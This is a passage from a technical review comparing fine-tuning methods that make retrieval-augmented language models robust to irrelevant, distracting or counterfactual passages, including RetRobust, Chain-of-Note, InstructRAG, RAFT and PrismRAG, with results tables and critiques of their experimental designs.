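For Natural Questions, the researchers kept only questions that the same GPT-3 model could answer, so it is unclear how many of them the smaller Llama-2-13B could answer. As a rough guide, Llama-2-70B answered 38.4% of the test questions correctly with the same prompt and no passages, and Llama-2-13B answered 29.6%, so the smaller model missed at least 23% of the questions that the larger one got right. If the gap to GPT-3 was similar, a substantial share of the training examples with random passages had target answers that Llama-2-13B could neither find in the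 passages nor recall. Training on such targets made Li and colleagues' models less likely to follow relevant passages.

### What the mixture adds

To isolate the effect of the mixture, Yoran and colleagues compared the model trained on it with two controls, one fine-tuned without passages and one with only top-ranked passages. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| Dataset | Passage in the test | Trained without passages | Trained on top-ranked only | Trained on the mixture |
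|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 34.1 | – | – |
| | Top-ranked | 42.8 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| | Low-ranked | 37.0 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| | Random | 31.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
| 2WikiMQA | None | 42.2 | – | – |
| | Top-ranked | 64.6 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| | Low-ranked | 40.8 | 43.9 | 45.0 |
| | Random | 40.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| StrategyQA | None | 69.8 | – | – |
| | Top-ranked | 67.1 | 69.0 | 70.1 |
| | Low-ranked | 66.6 | 68.1 | 68.6 |
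| | Random | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.9 |

Compared with training on top-ranked passages only, training on the mixture raised scores by 2.4 points on Natural Questions, 4.1 on 2WikiMQA and 3.0 on StrategyQA when the model was tested with random passages. It made no clear difference when the model was tested with top-ranked passages. The largest loss there was 0.6 points on Natural Questions, which is no more than the standard deviation between training runs.

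On two of the datasets, Natural Questions and 2WikiMQA, the model trained on the mixture appears to use passages selectively rather than ignore them in general. With top-ranked passages, it scored 45.7 on Natural Questions, 11.6 points more than the control trained and tested without passages. On 2WikiMQA the difference was 24.7 points. With random passages, it scored within 0.6 points of that control on both datasets.

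The pattern was different on StrategyQA, where the model trained on the mixture scored 70.1 with top-ranked passages, 69.9 with random ones and 68.6 with low-ranked ones, while the control scored 69.8 with none. A model that had learned to ignore every retrieved passage would get similar scores. The top search result may be of little use for these questions, in which case the test cannot distinguish a model that ignores only unhelpful passages from one that ignores them all.

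The blank cells in the table also matter, because Yoran and colleagues did not test the mixture-trained model without passages. The closed-book figure therefore always comes from a different model. If training on the mixture had raised closed-book accuracy on Natural Questions to 36%, for example, a score of 33.8% with random passages would mean that the passages still lowered accuracy.

Training without passages produced much of the improvement over prompting. With random passages on 2WikiMQA, the prompted model in the earlier table scored 17.5, the control trained without passages scored 40.4, and the model trained on the mixture scored 41.6. On Natural Questions, the corresponding scores were 22.0, 31.1 and 33.8. Since the control saw no passages in training, it probably improved by learning to keep to the format and finish its answers, which fits the loops found in the error analysis.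 Yoran and colleagues also report that, on Natural Questions with top-ranked passages, the model trained on the mixture scored 45.7, while no prompted version of Llama-2-70B scored above 42.4. But the 13-billion-parameter control reached 42.8, so training on the task without passages was enough to match the larger model.

### Random passages are an easy test

The clearest gains came with random passages, which are the easiest to recognize as irrelevant. Model C in the earlier invented example would also do well on this test, even though it ignores only passages on other subjects.

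Many of the low-ranked passages are useful. With them, the model trained on the mixture scored 37.9 on Natural Questions, compared with 34.1 for the control without passages. The entailment filter gave a probability above two thirds to 21.2% of the answers that the prompted model produced with low-ranked passages, compared with 0.6% for random ones. The low-ranked condition therefore combines gold passages with distractors, and the average score does not separate the model's performance on the two. Neither training nor testing included counterfactual passages, so the results do not show how the model handles false ones.

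Shen, Blloshmi and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, ran a better test for distractors. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Vicuna models with 7 to 33 billion parameters on five question sets, replacing 0%, 20% or 50% of the gold passages with distractors. For each distractor, they took the top ten search results and chose the one that shared the fewest words with the answer. Only about 2% of these distractors contained more than half of the answer's words. As in RetRobust, the training target was the answer alone, with no relevance label.

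Performance with gold passages held steady even when distractors replaced half of them in training, and it sometimes improved on MuSiQue, a multi-hop set. Performance with distractors rose with their share in the training data. When that share was 50%, models did nearly as well with distractors as models trained and tested without passages on three of the five sets, which cover general knowledge, science and Amazon products. The product questions are weak evidence, since most of them have yes-or-no answers and the models know little about the products. Distractors still did some harm on MuSiQue and on TopiOCQA, a set of conversational questions. Shen and colleagues suggest that the longer inputs in these two sets may need more training data.

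These results support selective use more strongly than the RetRobust ablation does, because the same models handled both gold passages and on-topic passages that lacked the answer. The results apply to models trained and tested on the same question set and prompted to use their own knowledge if the passage was unhelpful.

### Transfer to new questions

Yoran and colleagues also trained models on 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA together and tested them on two datasets held out of training, Bamboogle and Fermi. The table also includes the prompted model whose worked examples contained no passages.

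| Dataset | Passage in the test | Prompted | Trained without passages | Trained on top-ranked only | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | None | 47.4 | 40.8 | – | – |
| | Top-ranked | 68.0 | 57.4 | 61.3 | 64.7 |
| | Random | 39.5 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 43.6 |
| Fermi | None | 27.7 | 29.3 | – | – |
| | Top-ranked | 27.4 | 31.3 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| | Random | 22.1 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.6 |

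On Bamboogle, the model trained on the mixture beat both trained controls whether the passages were top-ranked or random, so some of what it had learned carried over. But the prompted model beat it when both had top-ranked passages, and the prompted model with no passage also beat the mixture-trained model with random ones. Fine-tuning seems to have reduced some general skill, since the control trained without passages scored 6.6 points lower than the prompted model when neither had a passage. The comparison is not quite even, because the trained models received one worked example and the prompted model received four.

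On Fermi, training on the mixture had no advantage over training on top-ranked passages only. The model trained on the mixture scored about the same when given top-ranked passages as the control without passages, so the passages contributed little. Bamboogle has only 120 questions and Fermi 286, so differences of two or three points mean little.

*Where Does Robustness Live?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival method, later retested RetRobust with less favourable results. The released Natural Questions version averaged 56.1% accuracy over seven datasets, against 59.9% for Llama-2-13B without the special training.

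### Noise-tolerant tuning in Zero-RAG

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-RAG*, use a similar mixture as part of a method for shrinking the collection that the retriever searches, by deleting what the language model already knows. For a sample of Wikipedia sentences, they generate questions from each sentence and measure how many the model answers correctly without help. A smaller model learns to predict this score for the rest of the 138 million sentences, and the system deletes those with the highest scores, typically 30% of the collection. A search on a subject the model knows may then return nothing useful, so a classifier called a router sends questions that the model should be able to answer straight to it, without a search. Noise-tolerant tuning prepares the model for searches that still return irrelevant sentences.

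Part of the motivation is an experiment on questions that the model had answered correctly from memory. Adding a passage containing the same knowledge lowered accuracy by about 20 points, which *Zero-RAG* takes as a sign that redundant text distracts the model. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports a similar effect in models of up to 3 billion parameters, where gold and noisy passages turned correct answers into wrong ones at about the same rate. Both measurements overstate the net harm because they include only questions that the model got right without a passage, so adding text could lose correct answers but not gain any.

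The training data have three formats: a question with relevant documents, a question with noisy documents and a question alone. The loss adds one term for each:

loss = −E[log P(a | q)] − E[log P(a | q, r₊)] − E[log P(a | q, r₋)]

Here q is the question, a the answer, r₊ the relevant documents, r₋ the noisy ones, and E an average over the training examples. The target is the same in all three terms, as in RetRobust. The term without documents is new, and it directly trains the model to answer from memory. Luo and colleagues describe no step for removing questions the model cannot answer, so the risk from unsupported targets is at least as great as in RetRobust.

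They report the trained model's score without passages, which is missing from the RetRobust ablation. Each cell below gives exact match without retrieval and then with it, using the full collection.

| Model | PopQA | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8.0 → 11.8 | 32.7 → 35.4 | 68.8 → 71.2 | 33.3 → 45.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 13.0 → 30.3 | 32.6 → 38.8 | 68.7 → 75.6 | 39.8 → 55.0 |
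| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.3 → 16.4 | 46.2 → 43.4 | 81.4 → 79.3 | 52.0 → 50.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, tuned | 32.8 → 38.9 | 47.5 → 49.1 | 82.2 → 81.5 | 55.4 → 65.2 |

In all eight comparisons, the effect of retrieval on the score was more favorable for the tuned model than for the untuned one. If tuning had taught the models to ignore context in general, the opposite would have happened. The clearest evidence comes from the 8-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA and TriviaQA, where tuning barely changed the closed-book score but more than doubled the gain from retrieval. The 70-billion-parameter model's results on PopQA show why the closed-book score is needed. Tuning raised its score by 22.6 points with retrieval and by 16.5 points without it, so most of the improvement did not depend on passages. On TriviaQA, retrieval still slightly lowered this model's score after tuning.

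The ablation is less informative about noise. With 30% of the collection deleted, the full system scored 82.4 on TriviaQA and 48.5 on HotpotQA, compared with 80.6 and 42.8 without the tuning. Removing the tuning removes all three training formats at once, so the drop could come from losing the relevant documents or the practice at answering questions. Luo and colleagues did not train a model on the other two formats alone, which would have shown what the noisy documents contribute. Their results for Qwen-2-72B don't help either, because the row for the tuned model without retrieval repeats the Llama 3.3 figures exactly.

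## Chain-of-Note: writing an assessment of each passage before answering

In *Chain-of-Note* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the model writes a short note assessing each retrieved passage before it answers, so a note that dismisses a passage can change the answer. KAFT's relevance label comes after the answer and so cannot affect it, and RetRobust uses no relevance label.

### Three kinds of note

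Yu and colleagues distinguish three situations. The sample notes below, written for illustration, apply them to the Warsaw Pact question.

- **The passage answers the question.** The model takes the answer from the text: *The passage states that the remaining members met in Hungary in February 1991 and disbanded the alliance. The answer is Hungary.*
- **The passage gives useful context but no answer.** The model combines the passage with its memory: *The passage covers the founding of the Pact in Poland in 1955, not its end. I recall that the members later dissolved it in Budapest. The answer is Hungary.*
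- **Neither the passage nor memory is enough.** The model abstains: *The passage is about a spaceship in a film, and I do not know where the Pact's last meeting took place. The answer is unknown.*

If every passage is irrelevant but the model knows the answer, it should still give it.

In one of the paper's examples, a model uses a note to identify a distractor. The question is when the United States last hosted the Summer Olympics, and the search results include a passage about Chicago's bid for the 2016 games. A model trained without notes answered "2016". The model trained with notes wrote that the passage did not mention whether the bid had succeeded, found the right year in another passage and answered "1996".

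### Training on a larger model's notes

Yu and colleagues sampled 10,000 questions from the Natural Questions training set and prompted a larger model to write the notes, giving it instructions and examples of all three types. The larger model is ChatGPT in the 2023 version of the paper and GPT-4 in the 2024 revision. After checking a small subset of the notes by hand, they fine-tuned Llama-2 7B to write both the notes and the answer when given a question and passages.

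The notes are much longer than the answers. If five notes contain 200 tokens and the answer contains 5, the answer makes up only about 2% of the tokens the model is trained to predict. In early trials, giving every token equal weight in the loss slowed training and sometimes made the answers worse. Yu and colleagues therefore computed the loss on the notes and answer together half the time, and on the answer alone the other half.

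Using another model's notes also creates a problem for abstention. "Unknown" is the right target only when Llama-2 7B lacks the fact, but the notes come from a model that has stored far more facts. When the larger model supplies a missing fact from memory, its note may train the smaller one to answer even when it lacks that fact. KAFT avoids this by collecting each model's own closed-book answers. The instruction printed in the 2024 revision tells the model to answer directly if no passage is relevant and never mentions abstaining, so the model has to learn from the examples when to abstain.

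### Results with noisy passages

For the noise tests, Yu and colleagues kept only questions for which the retriever had found a relevant passage, then filled each prompt with relevant and noisy passages in fixed proportions. The noisy passages came from the search results for the same question, so most were probably distractors, which make a harder test than random passages. The control was Llama-2 7B trained on the same data to answer without notes. The scores are exact match, averaged over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQ, whose questions come from Google's search suggestions.

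| Share of noisy passages | Trained without notes | Trained with notes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39.7 | 47.7 | 7.9 |
| 80% | 54.5 | 57.7 | 3.2 |
| 60% | 59.0 | 61.2 | 2.2 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 63.0 | 65.7 | 2.8 |
| 0% | 64.9 | 67.7 | 2.7 |

The model with notes still uses its passages, since it scores 20 points higher when all of them are relevant than when none are. It also beats the control when there is no noise, which is further evidence that it does not ignore context in general. That gain cannot come from setting aside bad passages, because there were none. Notes seem to add two or three points in general, perhaps through more careful reading, and about five more when every passage is noisy. With only noisy passages, the model still did slightly worse than a Llama-2 7B fine-tuned and tested without passages, so the noise caused some harm.

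The gain was smaller with ordinary search results. On Natural Questions, the retriever found a relevant passage for 73.8% of questions. Notes added 1.2 points on those questions and 2.3 on the rest, for an overall gain of about 1.5 points.

The 2.3 points are also well below the 7.6 that notes added on Natural Questions when all the passages were noisy. In that test the researchers withheld relevant passages that the retriever had found, whereas here the search itself had failed. Questions on which search fails are probably also harder to answer from memory, so recognizing that the passages are useless helps less. The artificial test may therefore overstate how much notes help in practice.

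### Questions beyond the model's knowledge

Yu and colleagues tested abstention on RealTimeQA, a set of questions about recent events that were not in Llama-2's pretraining data. The control declined to answer 6.1% of the questions, and the model trained with notes declined about 16.6%. F1 hardly changed, at 19.9 without notes and 20.3 with them, so the extra refusals seem to have replaced mostly wrong answers.

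The model still attempted about 83% of the questions. Exact match cannot be higher than F1, so its answers to at least 63% of all the questions did not match the reference. For the control, which scored 15.6% exact match, the figure was 78%. The notes made the model abstain more often, but it still usually answered when it should have declined.

Writing notes also made decoding about 20 times slower, increasing the average time per question from 0.61 to 12.02 seconds on eight A100 GPUs.

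### Notes, noisy data and the teacher

The control model was trained on the same data without the notes, so practice with noisy passages cannot explain the difference between the two models. Learning from the larger model's writing could explain it, since only the model with notes did so. To test this, a third model could be trained on explanations that the larger model wrote without assessing the passages, but Yu and colleagues did not train one.

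Notes also improved GPT-4's answers through prompting alone, where they beat ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and that gain can't come from a stronger teacher. In the 2024 revision, a model trained with a hybrid version of the method took 0.61 seconds per question, too little time to write notes, yet it beat the control at every noise level and was only slightly less robust than the full version. Some of the benefit therefore comes from training on notes, even if the model does not write any before it answers.

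### InstructRAG: the model explains its own training answers

In *InstructRAG*, Wei, Chen and Meng (2024) did not use a stronger model as the teacher. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a question, its retrieved passages and the correct answer, and asked it to identify the useful passages and explain how they led to the answer. They then fine-tuned the same model to write this explanation, or rationale, without being shown the answer. In the table below, a response counts as correct if it contains the reference answer. The third column of scores comes from a model that was not fine-tuned but had two sample rationales in its prompt.

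| Dataset | No passages | Passages | Passages and sample rationales | Fine-tuned on answers | Fine-tuned on rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 22.8 | 62.3 | 64.2 | 61.0 | 66.2 |
| TriviaQA | 69.4 | 71.4 | 76.8 | 73.9 | 78.5 |
| Natural Questions | 46.6 | 56.8 | 62.1 | 56.6 | 65.7 |
| 2WikiMQA | 45.6 | 43.4 | 50.4 | 56.1 | 57.2 |
| ASQA | 30.6 | 40.0 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 47.6 |

Training on rationales beat training on answers on all five datasets, so the gain does not require a stronger teacher. Using Llama-3-70B-Instruct to write the rationales added only 0.8 points on PopQA and 1.5 on ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions. Much of the gain did not require training either, because putting two sample rationales in the prompt beat fine-tuning on answers on four of the five datasets. RetRobust, retrained on the same Llama-3 model, scored 1.4 to 4.5 points below fine-tuning on answers.

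The scoring method favours rationales because a long response has more chances to contain the right words, a bias Wei and colleagues acknowledge. When GPT-4o judged the answers on Natural Questions instead, the advantage over fine-tuning on answers fell from 9.1 points to 4.6.

Their ablations also cast doubt on whether assessing the passages is what helps. In one, the model wrote its training rationales without seeing any passages, so it could only explain the answer from memory. The model trained on these rationales still scored 64.5 on PopQA and 45.2 on ASQA, preserving about two thirds and a little over a third of the gain over fine-tuning on answers alone. In another ablation, the rationale was a fixed template that listed the passages containing the answer string and then gave the answer, so it judged relevance without explaining it. This scored 59.6 on PopQA, below fine-tuning on answers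 alone, but 46.3 on ASQA, above it. String matching mislabels some passages, which may explain part of the template's poor result on PopQA.

InstructRAG does not train the model to abstain. If no passage fits the answer, the model is prompted to explain the answer from its own knowledge, even if it lacks that knowledge. On the PopQA test set, the retrieved passages contained the answer for 68.7% of questions, and the model could answer 22.8% without passages. If the training questions are similar, at least 8.5% of them have an answer that neither source supplies. For those questions the model has to invent a justification, and fine-tuning trains it to do so. Across the five training sets, 89% of rationales contained the correct answer, compared with 98% when at least one passage contained it. Wei and colleagues leave filtering out bad rationales to future work.

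A written rationale also may not be the reason for the answer. In one example from the paper, the dataset gives Catherine Tishem's birthplace as Norwich. In its rationale, the model interprets one passage as ruling out Norwich and another as pointing to Antwerp, then concludes that the answer is Norwich. String matching would mark this as correct, but a reader or a second model can catch the contradiction in the rationale.

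### Rationale training on a stronger model

Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025) compared several training recipes in *PrismRAG*, and their results suggest that the form of the reasoning matters. They retrained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each recipe, using the same source data and number of examples, and tested the models on 12 sets of questions from fields such as health, finance and law. The factuality score is the percentage of accurate answers minus the percentage of false or misleading ones, so abstaining is penalized less than being wrong.

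| Training | Average factuality |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4 |
| Answers only | 73.1 |
| Rationales written to fixed instructions (STaR) | 72.9 |
| Relevant quotes, then the answer (LLMQuoter) | 80.1 |
| Distractors and reasoning that quotes the passages (RAFT) | 80.9 |
| Distractors and self-planned reasoning (PrismRAG) | 83.8 |

The STaR version, the closest of these to InstructRAG, did worse than no training. Training on answers, the usual control in this literature, also did worse than no training. A method can therefore beat that control and still make a strong model worse.

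PrismRAG trains the model to write a plan for the question, follow it step by step and then answer. A judge model scores each training rationale, and the system rewrites those that fall short, making up to ten attempts at each. About a quarter of the training examples instead pair a gold passage with an altered copy, so the overall gain combines the effects of reasoning and distractors. Despite that gain, the score on FinQA, which covers financial reports, fell from 83 to 71. Eleven of the 12 test sets had only 100 questions each, so small differences on any one of them mean little.

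*HIRAG* (2025) also trains on distractors and divides the reasoning into stages: filtering passages, combining them, and then reasoning over them. The accuracy of *ClueAnchor* (2025), another reasoning-based method, stayed almost level as the researchers added irrelevant passages, but so did that of ordinary RAG. The paper suggests that ordinary RAG may have been stable because it was not using the retrieved evidence effectively. Stable accuracy in a noise test therefore does not necessarily show that a model handles noise well. InstructRAG's result is more informative because its accuracy rose with the number of retrieved passages, even though a larger share of them was noise.

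### Relevant but false

A relevance check doesn't filter out a counterfactual passage, because the passage is relevant. *RbFT* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the whole passage fluently around the false answer, in a style close to the original. For the edited Warsaw Pact passage, a note could describe the text correctly and still lead to a false answer: *The passage states that the remaining members met in Russia and disbanded the alliance. The answer is Russia.*

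None of the three note types covers this case. When a passage answers the question, Chain-of-Note trains the model to base its answer on the passage, as KAFT does, and none of the notes compares the passage with what the model remembers. Yu and colleagues expect notes to help resolve contradictions between passages. Notes make these contradictions visible, but they do not show which passage is true. The noise tests do not show whether notes help with false passages, because they use ordinary search results rather than passages written to be false. Teaching a model to question a relevant passage requires training examples in which such passages are wrong, and some later work uses reinforcement learning for this.

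## RAFT: distractors in training for a specialised document collection

A company that builds a RAG system for its own manuals knows in advance which documents the system will search. Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, compare this to an open-book exam for which the student already has the book. Using retrieval without fine-tuning is like taking the exam without studying, and fine-tuning on questions and answers alone is like studying without practising looking things up. Retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT) trains a model on questions about the collection together with passages from it, then tests the model on questions about the same collection.

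RAFT therefore aims to teach a model both what the documents contain and how to find the useful passage among several. This makes its results hard to interpret, because a model that has memorised the collection can perform like one that reads the passages well.

### Two kinds of training example

A share P of the training examples includes the gold passage, and the rest contain only distractors:

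P of the examples: Q + D\* + D₂ + … + Dₖ → A\*

1 − P of the examples: Q + D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₖ → A\*

Q is the question, D\* is the gold passage, the other Ds are distractors, and A\* is the training target. D\* can stand for several passages if the question needs them.

The target is step-by-step reasoning followed by the answer. GPT-4 generated the reasoning from the question, the passages and the correct answer. In one example, the question is in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The target quotes a passage linking the family to The Oberoi Group, quotes another placing the group's head office in Delhi, and ends with the answer "Delhi". It omits the third passage, about a hotel in Jakarta, whereas a Chain-of-Note target would include an assessment of every passage.

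The first format gives the model practice at choosing the right passage. The model has to find that passage and copy from it to reproduce the quotations, unless it has already memorised the text.

The second format instead has no gold passage in the prompt, so the model has to recall or memorise the answer, which Zhang and colleagues say is the purpose. A model can memorise that the head office is in Delhi without judging whether the Jakarta passage is useful. As the formula is written, both formats also have the same target, so the second trains the model to quote passages it has not been shown. Li and colleagues found that unsupported targets made models less likely to follow relevant passages. This risk may be more acceptable for a fixed collection, where the memorised facts are the ones users ask about, but it grows if the documents change.

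*Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses both RAFT formats, with four passages per prompt and P set to 70%, but changes the target answers. GPT-4o-mini writes them under instructions to use only the supplied documents and to say when these are not enough to answer the question. The second format therefore trains the model to abstain, whereas the original recipe trains it to recall an answer.

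### Results on medical, Wikipedia and programming questions

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B and tested it on five datasets. PubMedQA contains yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, and HotpotQA contains multi-hop questions about Wikipedia. The other three come from the Gorilla project's API benchmark, in which the model must write a correct call to a machine-learning library after reading its documentation. The main control was fine-tuned on questions and answers without passages, and they tested it with and without retrieval.

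| Training | Passages in the test | PubMedQA | HotpotQA | HuggingFace | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 56.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| None | Yes | 58.8 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 8.6 | 43.1 |
| Without passages | No | 59.7 | 6.4 | 61.1 | 84.9 | 86.6 |
| Without passages | Yes | 71.6 | 4.4 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 60.3 |
| RAFT, answers only | Yes | 68.3 | 25.6 | 59.1 | 86.6 | 83.2 |
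| RAFT | Yes | 73.3 | 35.3 | 74.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |

RAFT's largest gains are over the untrained model, but these are also the least informative. Zhang and colleagues attribute that model's poor scores to an answering style that did not match the reference answers, so much of the improvement may come from learning the expected format. Without this training, GPT-3.5 scored 41.5 on HotpotQA when given passages, higher than RAFT.

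The control, which was fine-tuned without passages, is a better comparison. Giving it passages lowered its score by 18 points on HuggingFace and 26 on TensorFlow Hub, so its training had left it poorly prepared to use them. RAFT avoided this loss, but on Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub it scored at most 0.3 points higher with passages than the control did without them. A model that had learned the libraries and ignored the passages could have achieved the same.

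RAFT beat the control's closed-book score by 29 points on HotpotQA and 13 on HuggingFace, which is better evidence that the model reads the passages. But Zhang and colleagues do not report how the RAFT model performs without passages, so the table does not show how much of its score comes from memory.

When RAFT was trained on answers only, without written reasoning, its score fell by 10 points on HotpotQA and 15 on HuggingFace. It also scored below the better of the two controls on PubMedQA, HuggingFace and TensorFlow Hub. Without the reasoning, HotpotQA was the only dataset on which training with a mixture of gold and distractor passages was clearly better than ordinary fine-tuning. The ablation removes the quotations along with the rest of the reasoning, so it does not show whether quoting matters in itself.

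### How many gold passages and how many distractors

Zhang and colleagues varied P on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The best value was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the dataset, and they suggest that including some examples without a gold passage usually helps.

Every prompt in this test contained the gold passage and four distractors, so the test did not measure whether training examples without the gold passage prepare a model for failed searches, which is the obvious reason to include them. It does show that such examples can help even when the answer is in the prompt. Memorised knowledge of the collection may make up for mistakes in reading. If so, the gain comes from learning the domain and is little evidence of how well the model rejects distractors.

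The experiments on the number of distractors provide more direct evidence about selective use. The researchers varied how many distractors accompanied the gold passage in training and tested every model with the top three search results. Training on the gold passage alone generally gave poor results. The best number of distractors was three for Natural Questions, two for TriviaQA and one for HotpotQA, although the main experiments used four throughout. Models trained with distractors were also less affected by changes in the number of test passages. They may have learned to search through their context, but a model that relied more on memory would also be less sensitive to extra passages. Separate scores for successful and failed retrieval would help to distinguish these explanations.

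### RAFT when the search succeeds and when it fails

*Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation* (Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues, 2025) reports those scores. The researchers used two IBM technical books published in 2024, after the training cutoff of their model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. A larger model generated questions and answers from the books, and the researchers split these into training and test sets. In the test, the system searched a collection of 34 IBM publications and gave Mistral the top five passages.

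The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama-3.3-70B judged correct. A search counts as successful if it found at least one passage from the document the question was based on.

| Training | Passages in the test | Book 1, search failed | Book 1, search succeeded | Book 2, search failed | Book 2, search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 56.4 | 94.1 | 58.9 | 72.5 |
| Without passages | No | 81.9 | 84.1 | 70.7 | 71.9 |
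| Without passages | Yes | 79.5 | 84.8 | 61.9 | 68.9 |
| RAFT | Yes | 78.4 | 87.6 | 75.1 | 78.5 |
| PA-RAG | Yes | 89.8 | 96.1 | 82.8 | 87.4 |

On the first book, RAFT raised accuracy by 22 points when the search failed but lowered it by 6.5 points when the search succeeded. With good passages, the RAFT model scored only 3.5 points higher than the control did on the same questions without any. The RAFT model had learned the book but used the passages less well than the untrained model, as would be expected if it disregarded context in general. Fine-tuning could also have contributed by damaging the model's general abilities, since its average score on four standard benchmarks fell by 5.4 points. On the second book, RAFT improved accuracy whether or not the search succeeded.

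Bhushan and colleagues suspect the fault comes from how RAFT assigns questions to its two formats. Each question appears either always with its gold passage or always without it, so the model may learn to read the passage for some topics and answer from memory for others. To test this, they trained a model on the first book with gold passages always missing for chapters 1 to 3 and always present for chapters 4 and 5. They compared it with their own method, PA-RAG, which assigns the formats at random. They measured recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the model's answer.

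For chapters 4 and 5, the divided training lowered recall by 6.9 points when the search failed, as expected of a model that had never needed to memorise those chapters. For chapters 1 to 3, it lowered recall by 3.9 points when the search succeeded. Bhushan and colleagues conclude that the model had learned always to ignore the context for these chapters. A 3.9-point loss suggests that the model used good passages less, but does not show that it ignored them completely. The result is still direct evidence that training on examples without a gold passage can make a model use retrieved passages less well, and that this effect can be confined to the topics of those examples.

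PA-RAG trains on several differently worded answers to each question, which usually places the same question in both formats. It also adds general instruction data and a phrase naming the domain. It beat RAFT in all four conditions, and it beat the untrained model even when the search succeeded, so training a model on a collection does not have to make it worse at reading that collection. The varied answers seem to matter most. Removing them lowered the overall score on the first book from 93.6 to 84.6. Showing RAFT every question in both formats, with one answer each, left its judged score almost unchanged.

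### PrismRAG: distractors that differ in a date or a place

RAFT does not control how confusing its distractors are. Kachuee and colleagues argue that passages taken from a collection may not be relevant enough to mislead a model, so PrismRAG makes a distractor by altering the gold passage.

In an invented example, the question is "Who won the city's marathon in 2023?" A language model first identifies the names, places and dates that matter. It then loosens the question to "Who won the marathon?", so that more than one passage could answer it. Finally, it rewrites the gold passage to describe another year's race with a different winner. The rewritten passage answers the loose question but not the original one.

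A model is then given a second prompt to score each distractor from 1 to 5 for relevance, power to mislead and similarity of format. Format includes length and line breaks, which could otherwise reveal which passage was altered. The system revises the distractor until it scores at least 4, for up to five rounds. The resulting 2,589 training examples all include the gold passage, so they teach the model to choose between passages.

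The instructions allow the model to change any combination of names, places and dates. If it changes the winner but leaves the year as 2023, the result is a counterfactual passage instead of a distractor. The scoring step is meant to prevent this by requiring that, when a reader compares the two passages, only the original leads to the correct answer.

An ablation on CRAG, a set of 643 questions with web pages, was meant to separate the effects of these distractors and PrismRAG's training in planned reasoning. The factuality score, accurate answers minus false ones, was 34.2 before training and 39.2 with both components. It was 37.0 in the row labelled as lacking distractors and 36.1 in the row labelled as lacking planning. Taken at face value, these scores imply that the distractors added 2.2 points and the planning 3.1.

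These figures are unreliable, however. The accuracy and error rates in the two rows give factuality scores of 36.1 and 39.2, which do not match the printed scores. The accompanying text also makes more sense if each row shows one component used alone, in which case the distractors would have added 2.8 points and the planning 1.9. The safest conclusion is that each component probably helped a little.

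Training made PrismRAG benefit more from retrieved passages rather than teaching it to disregard them. On the same CRAG questions, retrieval raised factuality from 33.0 to 34.2 for the untrained model and from 33.2 to 39.2 for PrismRAG, a gain five times as large. Training also made the model abstain far more often on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions asked without passages. This reduced its correct answers from 20% to 14% and its false ones from 36% to 22%.

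### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Amiraz and colleagues replace the division into easy and hard distractors with a continuous score. They give a model one question and one passage without the answer, and tell it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer and not to use its own knowledge. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

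A score near 0 means that the model would almost certainly abstain, and a score near 1 means that it would almost certainly answer. The score takes little compute because it requires only the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE". However, a model may answer correctly from memory despite the instruction, which raises the score even though the passage has not misled it. The researchers therefore use the score mainly to compare passages for the same question.

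Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those lower down. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results, made the top-ranked irrelevant passages even more distracting. A better search system can therefore give the generator fewer irrelevant passages, but each one more harmful. The distraction scores also agreed closely across seven models, so passages chosen because they distract one model should also distract the others.

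The researchers also subtracted the answer's vector from the question's before searching, to find harder passages than search alone would. This favours passages that are on the subject but lack the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote distractors of four kinds: passages on a related topic, hypothetical or past situations, denials of a wrong answer, and tentative claims. One passage calls it a misconception that the song "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B gave that film as its answer even though the gold passage was in the same prompt. For about 48% of questions, the most distracting passage came from a method other than reranked search.

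Hard distractors, those scoring above 0.8, also lowered accuracy on Natural Questions when they appeared beside a gold passage, by 6 to 11 points across the seven models. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 81.1% to 75.2%, while distractors scoring below 0.2 lowered its accuracy by only one point.

### Training on the hardest passages

Amiraz and colleagues then fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions from Natural Questions, with five passages per question. One training set used the top five search results and another used reranked results. The third, called Hard, used the most distracting passages from all the methods combined, and half of its prompts included a gold passage. Amiraz and colleagues chose the passages before training, whereas Fang and colleagues' RAAT method picks the hardest passage during training.

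Averaged over ordinary, reranked and hard test prompts, the Hard set gave the best overall accuracy in seven of eight comparisons across two models and four question sets. The separate results for Natural Questions are less one-sided:

| Model | Training | Ordinary search, gold present | Ordinary search, no gold | Hard distractors, gold present | Hard distractors, no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
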